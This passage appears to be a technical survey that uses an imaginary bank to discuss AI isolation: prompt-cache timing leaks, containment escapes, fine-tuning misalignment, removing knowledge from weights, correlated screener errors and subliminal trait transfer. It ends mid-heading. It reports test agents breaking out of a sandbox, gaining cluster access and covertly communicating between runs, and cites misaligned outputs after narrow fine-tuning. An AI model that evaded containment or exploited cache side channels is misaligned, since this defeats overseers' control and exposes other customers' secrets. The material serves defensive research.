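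Prompt caching lets a model reuse work when two prompts begin with the same text. Before a model can write its first word, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it needs when it processes later tokens. In chat models these results depend only on the token itself and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the machine can compute the results for those tokens once and reuse them. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, even if everything after it is identical.

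Many prompts begin with the same text. A coding agent, for example, sends the same instructions and tool descriptions before every user's question. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 17 such openings from three popular coding agents and found between 1,559 and 8,794 reusable tokens in each. Providers pass on part of the saving from this reuse. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) notes that OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input to its GPT-5 models.

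### What a fast reply reveals

The time until the first word of a reply is roughly

T ≈ w + c(n − h),

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, h is the number at the start that the cache already holds, c is the processing time per token and w is the time spent waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token takes 0.1 milliseconds. A prompt of 5,000 tokens then takes 500 milliseconds if none of it is in the cache, but only 25 if the first 4,750 tokens are. Anyone who sends a prompt can measure this difference, unless w varies so much that it hides the gap.

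Suppose the imaginary bank's two assistants use the same provider and share a cache. The deal team's standard checklist begins with the target company's name, followed by several pages of fixed wording. Someone on the trading side who knows the wording could send the checklist with "Acme" at the top. A fast reply suggests that somebody has recently run it on Acme, which is all a trader needs to know, even though no document has crossed the wall. Unlike a covert channel with a hostile program at one end, this leak needs no cooperation from the deal side.

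The trader gets only one useful test of each guess, because sending the checklist puts it in the cache. A second attempt would then be fast whether or not the guess was right.

### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. The random letters made an accidental match with a real customer's text practically impossible. For comparison, they timed replies to new random prompts, collecting 250 timings of each kind. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured had less than a one-in-100-million chance of arising without caching.

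In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

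The timing test did not detect the cache in DeepSeek's service, so the count of eight is a minimum. The token counts in the service's replies confirmed that each user's cache was separate.

The changes mostly limited sharing to within an organisation, which does not help the bank if both desks belong to the same one. Gu and colleagues considered this a slight risk, because an organisation's owner controls who joins, but they suggested that a company could set up separate organisations for groups with different access. Giving each assistant its own key may not be enough to separate their caches. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer cannot simply buy a second one online. For customers who connect to it directly, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, and an organisation may have up to 100 workspaces. Customers who use its models through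 Amazon's or Google's cloud share one cache per organisation.

### Relay services and borrowed credentials

OpenRouter is a relay service that lets customers use many companies' models through one account. By default it forwards their requests under its own credentials, so a provider sees a single customer. In late 2025 Fahey tested three providers that kept separate caches for customers who connected directly. When accounts connected through OpenRouter instead, text from one account was in the cache for another at all three providers. This happened in every test at Groq and in 4.8% of tests at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

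OpenRouter knew which customer had sent each request, but the provider, which controlled the cache, did not. Virtu's alleged generic logins created the same problem, because they did not identify the person using them.

An observer doesn't always need to time replies to learn what is cached. Some providers state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, partly because they charge less for them. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues used these counts to study 28 of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter. One of their accounts could detect text sent from another on 12 models but not on one. The results for 11 models were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. They used only one pair of accounts, so the study does not show how much ordinary traffic is exposed.

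They also examined five open-source gateways that companies can run themselves. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and when two customers shared a credential, all five exposed one customer's cached text to the other. The bank needs a gateway to check its assistants' requests, but if the gateway forwards both desks' requests under one credential, it may merge caches that would otherwise be separate.

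Reading text that the observer cannot already guess is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed. Sun and colleagues later recovered eight consecutive words of their own test text through a relay service, but each word was one of only four candidates. They therefore identified one of 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits of information, using 258 requests including the controls. They estimate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 candidates per word, and they found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service. A leak that can only confirm guesses is therefore a serious threat to secrets with few plausible values, such as the name of a takeover target, but only a small threat to a long private letter.

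### Can customers detect each other's work?

A shared queue could also leak information, since one customer's long prompt might delay another's short one. Sun and Xiao tested for this delay at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, with other short requests just before and after it. The long prompt clearly slowed its own reply but had no detectable effect on the replies to the other requests.

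Earlier researchers had detected such effects in laboratory systems of one to four machines. Scale probably explains the difference, because a large service spreads requests over many machines. Heavy traffic can also hide the effects. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts disappeared under heavy load, when waiting took up most of the time. A bank that runs a model on a few of its own machines would be closer to the laboratory systems, so its two desks might detect each other more easily than two strangers could on a public service.

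### What separate caches cost

The obvious way to prevent these leaks is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users seldom send prompts that begin with the same long text. Coding agents have weakened that assumption, because thousands of users now send prompts with the same opening.

Designers have tried to limit leaks while still reusing some cached work. One method shares the cache only for text that the operator has registered as public and, starting at the first private word, keeps each customer's cache separate. Another shares everything but delays any reply whose speed would reveal another customer's text, so that it arrives when it would have without the cache. The user waits longer, but the processor still skips the repeated work. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes delaying replies only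 after someone has tried many different continuations of the same opening.

| Method | Cost compared with a fully shared cache | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each relay customer | 2.29 to 3.14 times the token cost (modelled) | Sun and colleagues |
| Shared public opening, separate private text | 1.7% to 2.5% higher token cost (modelled) | Sun and colleagues |
| Isolated caches, mid-sized model, moderate load | About 45% longer median wait for the first word | Yan and Zhang |
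| Separate cache for each account | 5.5% or 19.8% less work per machine, depending on the workload | Sun and Xiao |
| Shared cache with delayed replies | 1.6% or 2.3% less work per machine on the same two workloads | Sun and Xiao |

The overheads differ mainly because the workloads differ. The first two rows are for workloads in which every conversation is assumed to start with a long public agent prompt, the case where separate caches waste the most. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) also estimates from a simulation that separating customers only where their prompts diverge keeps about 93% of the benefit of sharing a cache.

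Sharing public text works only if someone classifies it correctly. The company name at the top of the bank's checklist makes everything after it sensitive, even though the checklist looks like a harmless template. Moving the name to the end would let the bank share the fixed wording safely.

Sun and Xiao's system delays replies to hide whether a text is in the cache, and this worked well. An observer who timed one reply was right about 99% of the time without the delay and at most about 54% of the time with it, where guessing gives 50%. In one test, the system delayed the affected replies by about a third of a second on average. It also has to report and bill the cached tokens as uncached, because the bill would otherwise show that the text was in the cache.

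The approach in *Mirage* lets the first few guesses through because a long secret takes many guesses to recover. This is a weakness for a bank, since confirming that Acme is a takeover target takes only one guess.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a shared service gave AI agents much more than the inferences a cache allows. OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with some safeguards off, and the service supplied software packages to all the test runs. Several runs could write to the service, and it could make outside requests for them, much as Tymshare's compiler had used its own authority on a customer's behalf. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the service to communicate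 as early as May.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that were violated. Mediation was incomplete because nothing adequately checked the service's outside requests. The writable storage let information flow between runs that should have been separate. Permission to fetch packages gave the agents far wider network access than they needed for that task, violating least privilege.

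### Two readings of the incident

Some people conclude that containment will fail against sufficiently capable systems, because designers can close only the routes they know about and a more capable agent will find more of the others. The incident gives this view some support, since the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues instead that this containment was badly designed, because every agent could reach a shared component with network access and the environment was not built to run hostile code. Browser designers assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also denies that the incident shows containment to be ineffective in general, but concedes that sound containment is hard to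 build, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

This second reading is easy to apply after the fact, since any escape shows that some barrier was incomplete. It can be tested only if engineers state in advance what a barrier should stop and then let capable agents attack it. One common barrier is the virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share physical hardware with others. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that when the company's strongest models attacked its new containment, agents in separate virtual machines on the same hardware could still pass information to each other.

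The result favours the first reading in one respect, because closing off a shared service did not end communication. The runs still shared the underlying machines, and Spectre had already shown that shared hardware can leak information between ordinary programs. But passing information between two isolated runs is far less harmful than reaching the internet, and a designer can block internet access even if the runs can still communicate. If the operator's own tests find the flaw, engineers can also repair the barrier before relying on it. Neither reading justifies assuming that a sandbox has no leaks because the known ones are closed.

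### Narrower services, encrypted memory and separate machines

A narrow, purpose-built service would have removed much of the risk at OpenAI. It could supply packages from a fixed list, accept no uploads from agents and make no outside requests. Such a service also has less code that could contain flaws. It is less convenient, because someone has to choose and update the packages, and an agent that needs one missing from the list has to wait. Engineers may also have to build and maintain several small services instead of one large product.

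Confidential computing protects data from the people and programs that run the machine. The processor encrypts a program's memory and gives the customer signed evidence of which code is running. A provider's administrator or another customer's program then cannot read the memory directly. The encryption uses some processing capacity, and the customer must trust the chip's maker. Confidential computing would not fix the prompt-cache leak by itself, since an encrypted cache can still produce a faster reply. It also would not stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to call.

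Dedicated hardware removes both the shared processor and the shared cache. Its main expense is paying for idle time. As an invented example, suppose a machine costs the same whether or not it is busy, and a public service keeps its machines busy 80% of the time. If the bank's own machine is busy 20% of the time, each hour of useful work costs the bank four times as much.

That machine would protect the bank from strangers, but information could still leak from its deal desk to its traders. To prevent that, the bank would need a second machine, and each would be idle more often. It could save money by giving only deal work its own machines and letting less sensitive departments share the rest.

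Separate machines also need separate controls. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* that a logical division becomes an enforceable security boundary only where credentials, privileges and failure domains are separate too. A failure domain is a group of parts that one fault can bring down together. If the same administrator account controls the deal desk's machine and the traders' machine, an intruder who steals that account's password can reach both.

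## Can a function be confined to part of a model's weights?

Running the bank's two assistants on separate machines does not help if both are copies of a model that the bank trained on its deal files. The model stores what it learned from those files in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and every copy has the same weights. Researchers can train a model to store much of what it learns about a subject in one part of its weights, which a developer can later remove. This works best when the weights are divided before the model learns the subject. But while that part is switched on, it can affect anything the model does.

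### Why an ordinary network has no internal walls

A language model learns by predicting text. For each training example x, the software computes a loss L(x), which measures how badly the model predicted the text, and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight θᵢ by a small step of size η:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ.

This rule does not confine an example about tax law to the weights that deal with tax law. There are usually no such weights anyway, because the same ones help to process text on every subject. The step therefore also changes the loss on any other example y, by approximately

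ΔL(y) ≈ −η Σᵢ (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂L(y)/∂θᵢ).

Training on x leaves the model's output on y unchanged only if no weight affects both outputs, or if the effects of the weight changes on y cancel out. Otherwise, training on one subject changes how the model handles another. This is often useful, since a model that has learned one programming language learns the next more easily. But the change involves no request across a boundary that a reference monitor could check.

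### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can change its conduct on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was asked about other things, some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick cash or advocated the eradication of humanity.

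The often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing results. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is a better guide to how far the effect spreads.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, so they could subtract any damage that fine-tuning itself might do. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it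 after both insecure-code runs, and three more showed it after one. The two that showed it both times each had more than 200 billion parameters (weights).

Other kinds of bad training data can misalign smaller models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40% of its answers were then misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, but they also appeared in everyday advice about relationships.

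Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, they could have stopped after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before it showed significant misalignment. This weakens the case that the effects of narrow training inevitably spread, but developers must test for side effects to know when to stop, and those tests can miss them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT models on insecure code and then on examples of good behaviour. The models passed the usual tests, but when the prompt resembled the original coding data, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Domingues and colleagues add that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score may hide the behaviour that matters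 to a particular user.

Confining the changes to a few weights doesn't prevent the effect. In their tests of open models, Schreiber and Goldstein left the original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is active, all text passes through it, so it can affect answers on any subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted models' internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

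### Marking data inside the model

A model could instead be designed to separate instructions from data internally. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "delete" normally has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context whether to treat it as an instruction or as data.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token different embeddings depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, the method groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Software outside the model decides which text is data, for example by treating every email as data, so an attacker cannot change the label by imitating the markers around an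 instruction.

The researchers added the rotation to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either in the data or among the instructions. A model that separates the two well follows it only when it is among the instructions. Models with the rotation scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the same models with ordinary text markers, and remained about as useful.

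Planted instructions also succeeded less often. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with ordinary markers | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The averages hide some failures. On the last test, for instance, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. The tests also used only fixed attacks in single exchanges.

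The rotation worked as intended, and a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in the model's first layer. But the later layers combine both kinds of text, and the model's weights determine what effect the rotation has. In Llama 3.1 8B, an internal signal that normally marks instructions was still active on 15% of the tokens in planted instructions, down from 39%. Further training could also teach a model to obey rotated text. ASIDE therefore makes a model more likely to follow the rule about data, but it does not enforce the rule. Planner and reader designs do not depend on the weights in this way, because they keep the text away from the model that acts.

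### Reserving weights for a dangerous subject

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each training example can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of each layer's weights for a subject such as biology before training begins. It then treats the training text in three ways:

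- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as ordinary passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Text without a confident label passes through normally and can update everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. After they removed the part of the weights meant to hold biology, the model predicted biology articles less well than models trained without those articles. Models trained without biology articles can still learn biology from articles about medicine or the environment. A stricter filter removes those articles too, but also discards what they contain about medicine.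 Removing the weights also made the model slightly worse at predicting general text, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 5% less computing power.

A second experiment measured leakage during an attempt to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was deliberately left unlabelled. The weights outside the part reserved for Spanish learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage was this low because the reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated them. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

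Retraining restored the biology knowledge only slowly. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data, to catch up with a model that had kept its biology knowledge. A model trained with the strict filter needed the same amount. A model treated with RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge after training, needed only 13 million tokens.

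In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They placed small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language beside the core of each layer. An operator can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Producing five such versions by filtering would take five training runs instead of one.

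Roland and colleagues measured what remained after removal by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted the removed subjects equally well. When half of the training text had no labels, the modular model matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model matched one 85% of the way through, because the filter had not removed the unlabelled half. Roland and colleagues suggest that even the modular model's figure was far from zero because, in small models, much of the skill in predicting specialist text comes from general knowledge of language, which the core has to keep.

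Roland and colleagues also deliberately let specialist text update the core about half of the time in their main experiment, which makes the model better at the subject but weakens the separation. With complete labels, the removal still withstood retraining on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge from either kind of model. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

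### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Most developers already have trained models and would rather not train new ones from scratch. Many of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Despite the name, experts do not usually specialise by subject. The design also does not stop training on a narrow task from affecting a model's wider behaviour, since both open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found emergent misalignment were mixtures of experts.

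In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add eight new experts to every layer and try to move hazardous knowledge into them. The new experts start as copies of the existing experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. During training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developer then removes the new experts and uses the unlearning method RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

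Jin and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. "Further training" in the table means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science datasets.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
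| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Further training with the new experts in place, then removal | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Clean-up only, after further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% after the experts were removed, so the remaining weights held almost two thirds of its original advantage over guessing. The clean-up brought the score close to chance, but further training returned it to 63.0%. The same happened with Intern-S2. The further training included no life-science sets, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights and the clean-up had only hidden it.

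Jin and colleagues emphasise the smaller rebound in the fifth row, from 32.4% to 42.8% for Qwen3.5. To get that result, the developer has to do the further training with the new experts in place and then remove them. The fourth row is closer to what happens when someone downloads a cleaned-up model and trains it. Removing the experts still had a lasting effect, because without it the score returned to 78.8%. Hacking knowledge also came back less readily, with Qwen3.5's score rising from 28.2% to 35.9% after the same kind of further training, compared with 57.6% originally.

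The removal and clean-up lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad knowledge test from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health subjects, which a hospital using the model might well need, accounted for 57% to 75% of such losses across the three models.

A developer wants hazardous knowledge confined to a few experts so that it can be removed, but would not want refusals of harmful requests to depend on a few experts, because anyone with the weights could remove those experts. Two papers on safety training for these models focus on parts that affect many tokens. *SEAL* (2026) focuses on the shared expert, which processes every token, and *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) focuses on the router.

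### Experts that a data owner can withdraw

A company may want to contribute to a shared model without handing over its data, and to be able to withdraw later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture of experts designed for this purpose. Each data owner trains one new expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model with 7 billion parameters. The owner then contributes the expert, along with a list of numbers that helps the router decide when to use it. Because no owner's data has changed anyone else's weights, deleting an expert also removes the influence of its data.

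An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly. To improve the router, each owner can train a classifier on its private data and use it to pick similar public documents. The developers then tune the whole router on those documents. After an owner withdraws, the other owners' routing numbers still reflect the documents it picked. Skipping the step avoids this and lowers the average score across 31 tasks only from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

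To test what happens when an owner withdraws its data, Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news. The model became worse at writing news and was largely unaffected on other tasks. But the public model, which was trained without the news collection, still wrote news reasonably well, scoring 76.0 on that task compared with 80.7 for the full model. Removing an expert lets an owner withdraw its data, but it doesn't remove abilities that the model also learned from other data.

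Training the experts separately has a drawback. In a smaller version with four data sets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power, but 51.5 with twice as much.

A model can reproduce some of an expert's training data while that expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents from its training data and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced about 70 of the documents (0.7%) almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on the collection. That rate may be acceptable for mathematics pages but not for deal files. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

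The imaginary bank could train one expert on its deal files and load it only for the deal advisers. The deal files would then have influenced none of the weights in the traders' assistant. This separation depends on the software that chooses which experts to load for each user, so that software becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so that no weights learn from it directly. Roland and colleagues compared filtered models with ordinary ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subjects but stayed close on the subjects they were meant to keep. The tests measured how well a model predicts specialist text, not whether it can complete a task such as breaking into a computer.

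Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. Sorting text by subject would miss traits that pass from one model to another through unrelated text. Neither filtering nor removable weights can stop a user from pasting the missing material into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this and present the method as one safeguard among several.

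Leaving data out of training is likely to work better for facts than for skills. A model that is good at analysing programs might find their weaknesses even if its training data didn't cover attacks, but it cannot work out a confidential takeover price from general knowledge. The bank can therefore keep deal secrets out of the weights by never training on deal files, and put the files in the deal assistant's context window when a task requires them.

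## Do models with a common origin fail independently?

Many designs have one model do the work and a second model screen the results. The imaginary bank might have another model read every message its deal assistant writes and block any that reveals a takeover. Separating these functions helps only when the screener catches something the assistant got wrong, and language models tend to go wrong on the same cases. The overlap is largest between copies of one model, but it is still substantial between models from different developers.

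A worker and its screener can have the same blind spots if they run on identical weights. A shared base model is therefore a shared component, even though weights that never change carry no information between the bank's two desks.

### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful messages, and a message goes out only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful messages. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is

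P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each filter's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 ≈ 2.6%, about ten times higher.

| Correlation between misses | Both filters miss | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
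| 0.1 | 0.7% | 85.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Two unrelated filters can have correlated misses because some harmful messages are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful messages are hard, and each filter misses 41% of those and 1% of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7% of harmful messages, a correlation of 0.3. An attacker who sent only hard messages would get 17% of them past both filters.

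Difficulty had a similar effect when language models judged their teammates in the card game Hanabi. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that differences in difficulty and accuracy alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models failed independently. Copies of one model failed together even more often. Mixing different models removed this extra overlap but not the part due to difficulty.

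Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap counts as excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the answer depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions a study includes. For a bank that relies on two filters, how often both miss the same case matters whatever the cause.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, compared with about 13% for random choice, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

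Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first set and 2.2 on the second, after adjusting for factors such as accuracy. A shared architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on the first set, the only set with architecture information. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Models bought from different companies may therefore still share an origin.

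Shared mistakes also distort screening. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the grader had given it too.

The correlation in the formula concerns how often both models are wrong at once, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 15 newer models from nine developers. On a mix of general tests, it averaged 0.53 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. For two filters that each miss 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would reduce the joint miss rate only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

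Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. In a set of 79 science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple choice, but every model failed on 10 of them when the models had to write their own answers.

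Adding more screeners soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of 0.391, the number of independent votes to which the nine were equivalent was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, adding more similar judges could not provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

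The overlap also varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while the correlation among a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. The bank cannot assume that two models that make different errors on one kind of task will also do so when they screen messages for deal secrets.

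### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The overlap may grow if a developer trains one model on another's output, for example to make a cheaper screener. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that such training can pass on traits not visible in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction saying that it loves owls, then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. Software discards replies that contain anything except numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining replies, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl. The student can also pick up harmful traits, such as the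 broad misalignment that sometimes results from training on insecure code.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time when training changed only a very small adapter, but 3% of the time when it changed all the weights. With far more data, the effect also appeared when training changed all the weights. Feng and colleagues therefore dispute the conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters of certain sizes.

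The effect can also depend on the instructions that accompany a question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13% when it had none. Before training, it named the wolf in 9% of its answers.

Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model trained on those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 60% in the best version of the experiment. A student from a different model family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

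Cloud and colleagues likewise found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than when the teacher and student were the same model. When both were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and the order of training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

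Different starting weights did less to prevent transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this training, Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested. Part of the signal was direct, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to words for its preferred animal. In one test between models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers excluded animal names.

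### What the theorem proves

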